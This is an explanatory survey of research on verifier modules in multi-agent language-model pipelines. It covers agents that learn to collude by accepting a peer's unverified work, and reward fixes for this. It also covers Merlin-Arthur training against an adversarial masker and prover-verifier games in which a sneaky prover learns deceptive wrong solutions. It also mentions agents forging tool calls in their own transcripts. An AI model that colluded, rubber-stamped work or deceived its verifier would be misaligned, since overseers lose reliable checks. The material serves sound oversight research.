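| Rewards stopped and both memories erased | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received rewards or feedback didn't collude in any of the 150 episodes run with each model. The agents evidently needed the reward to start colluding, but memory was enough to keep them colluding.

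The penalty produced the most surprising result. It applied to every acceptance without the log, whether or not the work was correct, so accepting earned an average of $10p-10$. For any $p$ below 1, this is less than the $10(1-p)$ earned by rejecting. The penalty had therefore reversed the incentive, yet most pairs carried on as before. They had only four episodes to notice this and might have adapted in a longer run.

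Replacing one agent with a newcomer didn't solve the problem either. While the reward continued, the pair was colluding again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 for DeepSeek and 13 of 15 for Gemini. When the reward stopped, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted between 56% and 99% of the time.

Deleting only the private notes left collusion at 66%, 100% and 90% after the reward stopped, so an agent can stay lenient without the notes that preceded its first lenient verdict. GPT-6-Luna relied more on the record of past messages and stopped colluding when that record was gone.

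The most reliable repair was to pass on the full logs. Cahyono then planted faulty work, and the formerly colluding agents accepted it in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases. These rates come only from pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so they may overstate how persistent collusion is in general.

### Paying for evidence instead of outcomes

Designers can't always widen the channel, and erasing memory removes much of what makes an agent useful over a long project. Luo and colleagues therefore change the model. During training, their agents play the original game and see the original scores, but the program that updates the weights uses a different reward:

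| Did the complete log arrive? | Verdict | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | 1 |
| Yes | Wrong | −1 |
| No | Reject | 0 |
| No | Accept | −1 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, even if the work is correct. The peer's reliability no longer affects the choice, so the designer doesn't have to adjust a penalty as the agents improve. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than rejecting without the log, so never verifying is not the best policy.

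An external program checks whether the log arrived. It cuts the log into 50-character pieces and looks for each one in the messages the peer sent. The log counts as received if at least 99% of the pieces appear word for word.

The training program also has to assign credit within a run, which contains hundreds of calls to the model but only 20 verdicts when it lasts ten episodes. It rewards each call for the result that call influences:

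- A verdict receives its own reward from the table.
- A message receives the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it affects what each agent can verify.
- A private note receives the reward of the agent's next verdict.
- A call made while solving a task receives 1 if the agent's final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.

The method applies GRPO to groups of four runs of the same task sequence. Suppose Alice accepts blindly once in one run and twice in each of the other three. If the program scored only whole runs, the first run would score above average, and training would reinforce everything in it, including the blind acceptance. Luo and colleagues instead compare each verdict with the verdicts at the same point in the other runs. If Alice rejected at that point in the other three runs, training makes her acceptance less likely.

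When all four runs contain a blind acceptance at the same point, their rewards are equal and comparing them gives no training signal. The untrained model first colludes between the second and sixth episodes, so Luo and colleagues trained on runs of six episodes, which include the period when some agents are still rejecting. They used 192 such runs, some with the message limit and some without, to train a small add-on to Qwen3.6-27B.

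### From 65 episodes in 100 to one

The test used ten sequences of ten episodes each, with tasks the model hadn't trained on. Under the message limit, the untrained agents colluded in 65 of the 100 episodes and the trained agents in one. The share of individual verdicts that were acceptances without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5%. Agents solved 87.0% of their own tasks before training and 86.5% afterwards, counting runs with and without the limit. With so few sequences, the uncertainty range for this change runs from a 5.2-point loss to a 4.0-point gain.

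The trained agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong, and received it more often than the untrained agents because they rejected more. After such feedback, the untrained model wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, compared with 32% for the trained model. When there was such a note, the untrained model accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for the trained model. These figures are approximate because keyword searches identified the notes.

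Luo and colleagues also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent still mostly followed the rule, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. Its example had little effect on the partner, which accepted without the log 69.0% of the time. Designers would therefore need to train every verifier whose approval matters.

The same add-on also worked when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit to 100 or 400 characters. In these tests, which lasted six episodes, the untrained model colluded in 40% to 52% of episodes and the trained model in at most 1.7%.

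The only ablation removed the reward for solving tasks to measure what it contributed. After four of the twelve training updates, the full method had reduced collusion over six episodes from 43.3% to 8.3%, and task success was 86.7%. Without the reward, collusion fell only to 25.0% and task success was 80.8%. Training the agents only on communicating and judging apparently interfered with their other work, which uses the same weights.

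No comparison experiment trained the model with outcome rewards, with or without a penalty, so the claim that rewarding evidence works better rests on the incentive calculation. The results also come from a preprint that covers one game and one trained model.

### What the reward leaves unchecked

Rejecting everything is a limited success for a verifier, because 87% of the rejected work is correct. The game has no verdict for "not verified", so a rejection can mean either that the work is wrong or that the log is missing. In a pipeline, a verifier without the log should be able to abstain, so that the designer knows to repair the channel.

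The agents can only properly check work when its log fits within the message limit. In tests without the limit, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of work whose log had arrived, almost the same as before training, so they hadn't learned to reject work indiscriminately. But they weren't much better at finding faults. The reported rates imply that they accepted 18 of 26 incorrect answers before training and 15 of 28 afterwards. Overall, the share of faulty work they rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%, but most of that increase came from the runs in which they rejected nearly everything.

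One possible reason is that the reward depends on whether the log arrived, not on whether the agent used it. Once it arrives, accepting without reading it earns an average of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, which is 0.74 when $p$ is 87%. Perfect judgement earns 1, but an agent that reads the log and judges correctly only 80% of the time earns 0.6, less than one that doesn't read it, so the original incentive returns at this stage.

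Cahyono's agents did much better with full logs, but the faults were planted and may have been easier to spot than mistakes agents make on their own.

Checking a verifier's reasons would close part of this gap. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scored models first on whether they recognised invalid mathematical proofs, then on whether they also located the error and explained it properly. Their average accuracy on invalid proofs was 12.3 points lower on the stricter test, so some correct verdicts had rested on faulty or incomplete reasons. A simple program can confirm that a log has arrived, but judging reasons requires another capable judge.

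That program also needs a record that the agents can't alter. Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs or logs that allow additions but no changes. They note that agents in the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face had forged tool calls in their own transcripts.

### Which verifiers face this incentive

The analysis applies to a verifier that learns from outcomes, remembers what it learned from earlier cases, and checks work that is usually right. It applies most strongly when the verifier often lacks the evidence it needs. An example is a code reviewer that remembers months of approvals and is told only whether each change later caused problems. Training on outcomes can have the same effect as memory, because the weights retain what the verifier learned.

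If the electronics shop's verifier has fixed weights and starts afresh with every question, it may still be too lenient, but not because earlier rewards taught it to be. A short memory may also be safe. In a small test with five pairs, Cahyono let GPT-6-Luna remember only its last two episodes after the reward stopped, and the collusion ended at once.

Many retrieval pipelines also supply the evidence automatically. In *MARCH*, one module breaks a generated answer into separate claims, and a checker compares them with the retrieved documents without seeing the original answer. Because the checker always has documents to compare against, it never has to accept or reject claims blindly. It could still learn to approve claims without checking them if nearly all of them were true and its reward depended only on outcomes.

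Some verifiers can fetch missing evidence. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a judge to decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, such as adding notes to every slide of a presentation. The judge receives recent screenshots and can call a second model to inspect the computer. If it doesn't request an inspection, it gets a larger reward for a correct verdict and a larger penalty for a wrong one.

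Training a judge built on a four-billion-parameter model raised its agreement with the true outcomes from 69.6% to 74.1%, averaged over three sets of tasks. Unlike Luo and colleagues' reward, this one is highest when the judge is right without looking further. This saves effort when the screenshots are sufficient, but if the agent under review almost always succeeded, the reward could encourage the judge to approve its work without looking at it.

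## A generator trained on helpful and misleading evidence

DAC rewarded its generator for abstaining when evidence was insufficient and added irrelevant passages during training, but none of its modules was designed to mislead the generator. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adds such a module, called Morgana. The generator, Arthur, receives some passages as retrieved and others with parts hidden by Morgana or a second module, Merlin. Merlin hides text to make the right answer more likely, and Morgana hides text to make a wrong answer more likely. Nothing in Arthur's input indicates which version it has received.

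The design is partly cooperative and partly competitive. Arthur and Merlin both succeed when Arthur answers correctly, while Morgana succeeds when Arthur gives a wrong answer. Arthur also acts as a verifier, because abstaining amounts to rejecting the evidence. Merlin and Morgana are search procedures with no weights to train. They look for the most helpful and most harmful cuts, respectively, given Arthur's current weights.

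### Why the verifier needs a third option

The names Merlin and Arthur come from complexity theory, where Merlin, the prover, tries to convince Arthur, the verifier, that a claim is true. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to image classification. Merlin picks a piece of the image, and Arthur has to name the class from that piece alone.

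Suppose the images show boats or islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Merlin could send a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island, a private code like the text classifier's. But Morgana can send sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". Arthur can avoid this error by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, which makes the code useless to Merlin too. Merlin then has to send pieces that appear in only one class, such as a hull.

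The text classifier's rival selectors applied similar pressure, but their judge could not abstain, and the theory behind them assumed that words were independent and that every module played optimally. Wäldchen and colleagues drop both assumptions. They measure how often Arthur succeeds with Merlin and how often Morgana fools Arthur, then use these two rates to calculate how informative Merlin's pieces must be.

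### One training step

Suppose the electronics shop's retriever returns a passage of five sentences for the question about the laptop from the summer sale. The training program hides one sentence at a time and records the probabilities that Arthur gives to the right answer ("14 days"), to abstention and to all other answers together. It might find:

| Hidden sentence | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
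|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 1. Most items can be returned within 30 days | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 2. Summer-sale items can be returned within 14 days | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 3. Laptops need their original packaging | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| 4. Refunds take five working days | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| 5. The summer sale includes laptops | 50% | 15% | 35% |

Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of the passage, which here is three sentences. Merlin hides the three whose removal leaves the right answer most likely (1, 4 and 3), so the sale terms and the sentence about laptops remain. Morgana hides the three whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely (2, 5 and 3), so Arthur sees only the general 30-day rule and the refund time, much as if the retriever had missed the page of sale terms.

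The method for finding influential text is AtMan, short for attention manipulation. It stops the model from attending to a sentence without removing the words, which leaves no gap or placeholder in the text. It needs one run of the model per sentence, whereas testing every possible selection of sentences in a 40-sentence passage would take more than a trillion runs. AtMan can also hide single words, but this takes longer.

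Arthur now answers the question from all three versions, and training reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L=\tfrac12L_{\text{Merlin}}+\tfrac14L_{\text{original}}+\tfrac14L_{\text{Morgana}}$$

The first two losses are $-\ln p_{\text{right}}$, which is zero when Arthur is certain of the right answer and grows as the probability falls. The third has two targets:

$$L_{\text{Morgana}}=-\tfrac12\ln p_{\text{right}}-\tfrac12\ln p_{\text{abstain}}$$

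If Arthur gives the right answer a probability of 85% on Merlin's version and 60% on the original, those losses are 0.16 and 0.51. If it gives the right answer 5% and abstention 15% on Morgana's version, the loss is 2.45. The weighted total is 0.82, and three-quarters of it comes from Morgana's version. The program changes Arthur's weights to reduce the total, then builds new masks against the changed model for the next batch of questions.

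Deiseroth and colleagues count a right answer, as well as an abstention, as a success against Morgana. Morgana's cuts sometimes leave enough evidence to answer the question, especially late in training, when Arthur is harder to fool. If only abstention counted, Arthur could learn to abstain whenever a passage looked damaged. Soundness would rise, but Arthur would also reject Merlin's passages.

The formula does not quite implement this reasoning, because the loss is lowest when Arthur splits its probability equally between the right answer and abstaining. If Arthur abstains with 98% probability and gives the right answer with 1%, its loss is 2.31, almost as high as the 2.45 for the Arthur that was 80% likely to be wrong. A loss of $-\ln(p_{\text{right}}+p_{\text{abstain}})$ would be low whether Arthur answered correctly or abstained. The published loss instead trains Arthur to keep some probability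 on the right answer even when the evidence for it is gone, which Arthur can do only from memory or by guessing.

### What two error rates guarantee

The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is the probability that Arthur fails to answer correctly on Merlin's version. The soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is the probability that Arthur gives a wrong answer on Morgana's. A generator that always abstains has a soundness error of 0 but a completeness error of 1, so both errors are needed to judge a generator.

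The guarantee concerns the precision of what Merlin selects. In the image classifier, this is the probability that another image containing the same piece belongs to the same class. A piece of sea has a precision of 50%, because it is equally common with boats and islands, while a hull has a precision near 100%. With two equally common classes and some assumptions about the data and about Morgana, the average precision is at least roughly

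$$1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s}$$

The first subtracted term covers cases in which Merlin's piece fails to convince Arthur. The fraction covers pieces that convince Arthur but also occur in the other class, where Morgana can use them. A low soundness error means that such pieces are rare there, because otherwise Morgana would often fool Arthur.

Suppose both errors are 10%. The denominator is then 1, and the precision is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. Someone who guesses the class from a piece with 80% precision still has some uncertainty, which the binary entropy function measures in bits:

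$$H_b(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H_b(0.8)$ is 0.72. The class of a balanced dataset carries one bit, so the selected pieces must provide at least 0.28 bits about it.

To judge whether 0.28 bits is a lot, Deiseroth and colleagues divide it by the information in the model's own answers. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that information is $1-H_b(0.9)$ = 0.53 bits, which gives an "explained information fraction" of 0.52. But the same 0.28 bits would give a fraction of 1 for a model with 80% accuracy and more than 1 for a less accurate model, which makes no sense for a share. Deiseroth and colleagues therefore also report a conditional version, which covers only questions that the model answers correctly from the complete passage, so the denominator is one bit.

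### Results on three datasets

The experiments used Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about single passages, some of them unanswerable. HotpotQA questions require facts from two articles and are all answerable, and TriviaQA has noisier passages. Training updated a small add-on to each model over 200 steps. Every model, including the untuned ones, was instructed to write "Reject" if the passage did not contain the answer.

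Each cell below gives percentages for the untuned model, the model after ordinary fine-tuning on complete passages, and the model after Merlin-Arthur training. Completeness and soundness are 100% minus the respective error, on the conditional measure:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 1B | 31 / 74 / 72 | 98 / 99 / 99 | 89 / 84 / 96 |
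| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3B | 48 / 79 / 80 | 98 / 99 / 97 | 83 / 78 / 97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Qwen 4B | 46 / 81 / 80 | 97 / 99 / 95 | 92 / 84 / 98 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 1B | 51 / 80 / 83 | 93 / 98 / 90 | 35 / 26 / 90 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3B | 61 / 84 / 86 | 94 / 99 / 94 | 51 / 28 / 92 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen 4B | 44 / 84 / 86 | 94 / 99 / 93 | 39 / 24 / 92 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 1B | 27 / 59 / 57 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 95 / 91 / 91 |
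| TriviaQA | Llama 3B | 43 / 60 / 63 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 62 / 95 / 93 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 4B | 37 / 62 / 62 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 91 / 92 / 85 |

On complete passages, accuracy was between 2 points below and 3 points above that of ordinary fine-tuning, so the added caution reduced accuracy little, if at all. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, soundness was 64 to 68 points higher on HotpotQA and 12 to 19 points higher on SQuAD, but the same or up to 7 points lower on TriviaQA.

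This pattern suggests that Morgana mainly supplies a kind of example that the dataset lacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on HotpotQA always rewards an answer, and it made all three models easier to fool than before training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to abstain. Merlin-Arthur training made the models harder to fool again without using any questions that people had marked as unanswerable, but completeness on HotpotQA was 5 to 8 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

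Deiseroth and colleagues report that wrong answers under Morgana's cuts fell by 25 to 60 points compared with the untuned models and by 2 to 50 compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These headline ranges don't match the table, probably because they cover all questions, while the table covers only those that each model could answer from the complete passage. Because of that restriction, the three soundness figures in a cell also come from different sets of questions. The untuned Llama 1B, for example, got only 31% of SQuAD right, and its 89% soundness applies only to that easier subset.

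The explained fractions are harder to reconcile with the formula. Deiseroth and colleagues report fractions between 0.29 and 0.62 after Merlin-Arthur training and between 0 and 0.45 after ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama 1B on TriviaQA, completeness is 99% and soundness is 91% under both kinds of training, so the formula gives about 0.55 for both. The reported fractions are 0.29 after Merlin-Arthur training and 0.03 after ordinary fine-tuning. Rounding can't produce gaps that large. The reported fractions must come from some other calculation, perhaps an average over many small batches, so the error rates are safer to compare.

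The experiments also don't show that the opponent has to adapt, because the comparison models never trained on passages with text missing. A fairer test would compare Morgana with a generator trained on randomly hidden sentences, or on masks made once before training, with the same rewards for answering and abstaining. DAC's generator improved with added irrelevant passages and no opponent, so simpler ways of removing text might achieve part of this gain. They would also take less time. For the smallest model on SQuAD, finding the masks added 3 seconds to a training step of about 6 seconds when the units were sentences, and 22 seconds when they were words.

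### Answers from memory

In the image classifier, Arthur sees only the selected piece, but in question answering it also sees the question and may remember the answer from earlier training. If Arthur has memorised every answer in a benchmark, it will be right on both Merlin's and Morgana's versions. Both errors are then zero, so the formula certifies a full bit of information from the passage, even though Arthur never used the passage.

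One experiment suggests that Merlin-Arthur training makes models rely less on memory. When Morgana hid nearly the whole SQuAD passage, models without this training were more likely to give the right answer than when a few sentences remained, because they answered from memory. The trained models did not show this rise.

*Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu's later blog post about the paper she co-wrote, closes the gap in the definition by counting only abstention as a success against Morgana. A correct answer from memory is now an error. Across five datasets and models of up to 32 billion parameters, the post reports that the rate of wrong answers on insufficient evidence was up to 35 points lower than with untuned models and 18 to 20 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gains are smaller than the paper's, but the models and datasets changed along with the definition.

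The post also describes training Arthur with GRPO, using a reward for answering correctly on the original or Merlin's version and for abstaining on Morgana's. This removes the incentive to split probability between two targets. However, this reward treats all of Morgana's passages as insufficient, including any that still contain the answer.

Parcalabescu's company, Aleph Alpha, used German administrative law to test an internal 30-billion-parameter model trained this way. The test had 100 questions about whether the file on a planned hydrogen pipeline satisfied a legal condition. In 22 cases, the file did not settle the matter. In one of these, a passage declared hydrogen pipelines to be in the public interest, but nothing established that this project needed the exemption in question. The model recognised 20 of the 22 cases as unsettled. The same model trained without Merlin and Morgana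 recognised 11, and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16.

The Merlin-Arthur model gave 5 wrong verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 15, but Opus 4.8 was still the most accurate system. Since the Merlin-Arthur model could have got at most 85 questions right, it must have abstained on at least 11 of the 78 questions that the file did answer. A planning lawyer might accept those abstentions in exchange for fewer wrong verdicts, but they are a real drawback that the paper's accuracy figures hardly show. The test was small, each system answered only once, and the developers ran the test themselves.

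The legal result is the best evidence that the learned caution carries over to new material, because the training data had nothing to do with pipelines. However, *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for doubt. It trained the same type of small add-on that Deiseroth and colleagues use to judge whether a passage contains the answer. Accuracy dropped by 22 points on datasets not used in training, and was lower than when the model was just asked whether the passage sufficed. This training had no opponent, so the drop may not apply to Arthur, but the Arthur paper's own results come from training and testing on one dataset at a time.

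### How far the guarantee holds

The bound given earlier is a simplified form of the one that Wäldchen and colleagues proved. For two equally common classes, the full version is

$$1-\epsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how good Morgana is, compared with Merlin, at finding convincing pieces, and $\kappa$ measures an awkward property of the data. Deiseroth and colleagues assume both are about 1.

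If Morgana is only half as good as Merlin at finding such pieces, $\alpha$ is 0.5. With both errors at 10%, the guaranteed precision then falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and the guaranteed information halves to 0.14 bits. The guarantees fall because a weak Morgana fools Arthur less often, so the measured soundness error understates how easily he can be fooled. Parcalabescu argues instead that a weak Morgana only makes the bound more pessimistic. That is true of a weak Merlin, whose failures raise the completeness error, but by the formula it is false for Morgana.

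Morgana's strength therefore matters, but its search is approximate. AtMan hides one sentence at a time, so it can miss evidence that occurs twice. If two sentences in the shop's terms both mention the 14-day limit, hiding either one hardly changes Arthur's answer, so both get low scores and Morgana may leave them in place. Parcalabescu reports that AtMan's choices agreed closely with a search over every possible selection, which is reassuring for passages short enough to search that way.

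An example by Wäldchen and colleagues illustrates the other quantity, $\kappa$. One class contains six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with six fish. The other contains six pictures with a single fish each and one with six fruits. Each individual fruit or fish appears once in each class, so its precision is only 50%. But Merlin and Arthur can agree that any fruit means the first class and any fish the second. This works on six of the seven pictures in each class, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the seventh. Both errors are therefore 1/7, and the simplified formula would guarantee a precision of 71%.

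In this dataset $\kappa$ is 6, because the misleading pieces are spread over six pictures in one class and concentrated in one picture in the other. With $\kappa$ = 6 and both errors at 10%, the full bound is exactly 50%, which guarantees no information. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that collections of real passages are rarely so lopsided and that a designer can filter out those that are, but they don't measure this. The only general upper limit on $\kappa$ that Wäldchen and colleagues prove is the number of possible selections in one example, which is 210 for a ten-sentence passage with four sentences left visible.

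The theorem also fits questions less well than pictures. It needs inputs that each belong to one of two classes, such as boats and islands. Questions have thousands of different answers, so Deiseroth and colleagues treat the right answer as one class and everything else as the other. But unlike "boat", which describes the picture, these classes describe Arthur's answer. If the correct class for every question is "right", that class is already certain, and the passage has no uncertainty about it to remove. They suggest choosing evaluation examples that restore the balance between the classes. Even so, the 0.28 bits is better read as a score built from two useful error rates than as a proven minimum for how much an answer depends on its passage.

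### Teaching the retriever from the generator's mistakes

MMOA-RAG's shared reward left the retriever untrained. Deiseroth and colleagues train theirs on the edited passages once Arthur's own training is over. A retriever of this kind turns questions and documents into lists of numbers and ranks documents by their similarity to the question. Contrastive training shows it a question with a set of candidate documents, some labelled positive and the rest negative, and reduces

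$$-\log\frac{\sum_{\text{positive}}e^{s(q,d)/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{all}}e^{s(q,d)/\tau}}$$

where $s(q,d)$ is the similarity between question $q$ and document $d$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between close scores. The loss falls when positives become more similar to the question than negatives.

Negatives about unrelated subjects teach the retriever little, because it can already distinguish them from relevant passages. Morgana's versions are much harder to distinguish. For the laptop question, one would be the shop's returns page without the sentence on summer-sale items. The retriever must learn to detect that sentence, which answers the question, to rank this version below the complete page. Merlin's versions serve as extra positives when Arthur answered correctly from them, and Morgana's serve as negatives when Arthur gave a wrong answer or abstained.

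Training with these examples ranked the right document first 2 to 11 percentage points more often than the usual training did. On SQuAD, using both kinds of edited passage worked better than using Morgana's alone. On SQuAD and HotpotQA, the baseline's negatives already included passages with the answer sentence deleted or replaced, which made it a more demanding comparison.

However, the original retriever already had little room to improve on these datasets, so Deiseroth and colleagues reset the last two of its twelve layers to random values before training. The gain shows that a partly reset retriever recovers better when trained with the edited passages, but an intact one may not benefit. Two of the three test sets also contained randomly masked passages as negatives, and training on Morgana's examples was good practice for rejecting these. Nobody then recombined the retriever with Arthur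 to test whether the pipeline's answers improved.

### When the evidence is false

Morgana can hide the sale terms but cannot write that summer-sale laptops have a 30-day return period. This limit makes it possible for Arthur to win the game. If Morgana could insert that sentence, the passage would look exactly like an honest one from a shop with more generous terms. Arthur could resist only by distrusting clear statements in general, including those in Merlin's versions. Ravindran and Cui's result on competing persuaders depends on the same restriction. Morgana can come close to lying by hiding single words, such as the "not" in "may not be returned", but in the main runs she hid whole sentences.

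Real document collections contain falsehoods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave language models health questions together with documents that experts had labelled helpful or harmful. They also used documents that a language model had written to mislead, for example by reversing a factual claim or adding false evidence. These fabricated documents substantially reduced how often the answers agreed with the medical evidence. The reduction was smaller when the model also received helpful documents.

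These models had not gone through Merlin-Arthur training. Deiseroth and colleagues did not test Arthur on fabricated documents, but they acknowledge that it would treat misinformation in its sources as proof. Abstention does not protect against this, because the false document answers the question clearly.

Merlin-Arthur training could even make matters worse. Amirshahi and colleagues found that misinformation about COVID-19 misled the models less than other health misinformation did, and they suggest that the models' earlier training explains the difference. If so, earlier training can protect a model from a false document, and Merlin-Arthur training weakens that protection by teaching the model to rely on the passage instead. That suits the shop, because its return terms exist only in its own documents. A pipeline that answers medical questions from the open web would be safer with a retriever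 that supplies several independent sources and a generator trained to detect disagreements between them.

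## Provers that try to convince or fool a weaker verifier

Morgana can hide text but not write it, so Arthur never sees an invented claim in training. By contrast, the prover in a prover-verifier game is a generator rewarded for persuading the verifier, and it can write anything, including false statements. The verifier's main protection is to check what it reads. This can work in mathematics, where someone who could not solve a problem may still notice a step that doesn't follow. The verifier is deliberately the weaker model because the goal is to let people or small trusted models check the work of stronger ones.

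### The original game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns its reward for the right answer, and the prover earns its reward when the verifier says yes, whether or not that is true. Their losses are

$$L_V=-\ln p(\text{right answer}),\qquad L_P=-\ln p(\text{yes})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer. The two losses are equal when the right answer is yes, so the modules cooperate on those questions. They compete on the rest.

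In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares contained a blue plus sign. It could inspect only part of the grid, and the prover sent it the coordinates to inspect. When there was a blue plus, the prover learned to send its location. When there was none, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier inspected that patch and classified the grid as having no blue plus.

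Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. They also searched directly for the messages most likely to make the verifier accept. The verifier still accepted every true case, and it rejected every false case from the retrained prover and 99% of those from the direct search. A second verifier, trained with a prover that shared its goal, rejected none of the false cases. The paper's tables label these figures "precision", but the captions use "specificity", the share of false cases rejected. Specificity must be the correct label, because a verifier that accepts every true case cannot have a precision of zero.

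A prover that shares the verifier's goal never argues for a wrong answer in training. The verifier can therefore treat the message as the answer without using the grid, much as the text classifier's predictor took its answer from a comma. Unlike the question-answering studies, this experiment compares cooperative and competitive rewards for the same modules. But the task was very small, and only the competitive verifier had trained against an opponent.

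### Why the verifier has to commit first

The game teaches checking only if the modules choose their strategies in the right order. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions, which differ in which module chooses first and when the problem becomes known.

Suppose the prover chooses first and the verifier then makes the best use of the prover's messages. If the answer to half the questions is yes and the messages reveal which, the verifier might say yes with 99% probability on those and 1% on the others. The prover's average loss is ½(0.01 + 4.61) = 2.31. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier can only guess and the loss is 0.69, so the prover does best to reveal nothing.

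If the verifier is given the problem before it chooses its strategy, it can output the right answer regardless of what the prover sends. Nothing it learns would help with other problems.

In the useful versions, the verifier commits to a rule before either module knows the problem. For example, it might accept only if it finds a blue plus at the location the prover sends. The prover then does best by sending a plus's true location whenever there is one. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in these versions is complete and sound. If both modules choose their strategies simultaneously, good protocols are still equilibria, but there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores all messages, because neither module can start a useful exchange alone.

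### One round on a school mathematics problem

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI. When they trained a model in the ordinary way, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each question, and eventually became almost unreadable. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging solutions from less heavily trained models. Kirchner and colleagues say these solutions lack legibility, the quality that lets a reader follow a solution well enough to spot any errors.

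The game has two provers and a verifier, which is a much smaller model that scores solutions. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that score highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that score highly. Both provers are the same model with different prompts. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, so it cooperates with the helpful prover and competes with the sneaky one.

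One of the problems concerns Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. She is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The father is therefore 45. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The verifier trains on a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions, which come from the original prover and, in later rounds, from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover, in one role or the other, writes several solutions to each problem in a separate half of the dataset. The verifier scores them, and an answer key shows which are correct.
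3. Reinforcement learning makes the solutions with higher rewards more likely. In the main runs it stops when wrong solutions from the sneaky prover score as high as correct ones from the helpful prover.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data. Both models return to their starting weights for the next round, so only the data carry over.

In the first round, the helpful prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. The sneaky prover also calculated 9 for Shawna, but gave five times 9 as 36. By the third round, the sneaky prover instead multiplied Aliya's age by five to get Shawna's, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Each multiplication was correct, so a verifier that only checked the arithmetic would have missed the error.

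The reward compares each verifier score with the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. A score above the average becomes the reward, with a minus sign if the solution doesn't suit the role. Every other solution earns −1. With made-up scores, the rewards are:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 2 | 2 | −2 |
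| Wrong but convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In this example, the helpful prover is penalized less for a convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues' own theorem requires the opposite, that any correct solution get the helpful prover a higher reward than any wrong one. They accepted this violation because putting persuasion first worked better in practice.

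The alternative reward was a fixed penalty for solutions that didn't suit the prover's role and the verifier's score for all others. With this reward, the sneaky prover did not consistently take longer to fool the verifier in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers developed different styles, so the verifier could tell which one had written a solution without checking the solution itself. A very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout this training. Under the main reward, it could do so almost perfectly at the end of the first round but no better than chance in the last.

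### How robust the verifier became

The relative sizes of the models mattered. Measured by the computing power used for their initial training, the results were:

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training and weak provers that were hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the verifier became harder to fool |
| Equal | Accurate provers that were hard to follow, and a verifier that did not become more robust |

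A very small verifier may be unable to check the prover's work. If the prover and verifier are the same size, the sneaky prover may predict the verifier's mistakes more easily. Kirchner and colleagues offer these explanations tentatively because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

To test robustness, the researchers took the verifier from each of five rounds and trained new provers against it, only in the sneaky role, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks beat a verifier one-hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier one-thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last round, although the attacks took longer to succeed. The tests covered only three ways of searching for errors, so they don't establish soundness against every possible prover.

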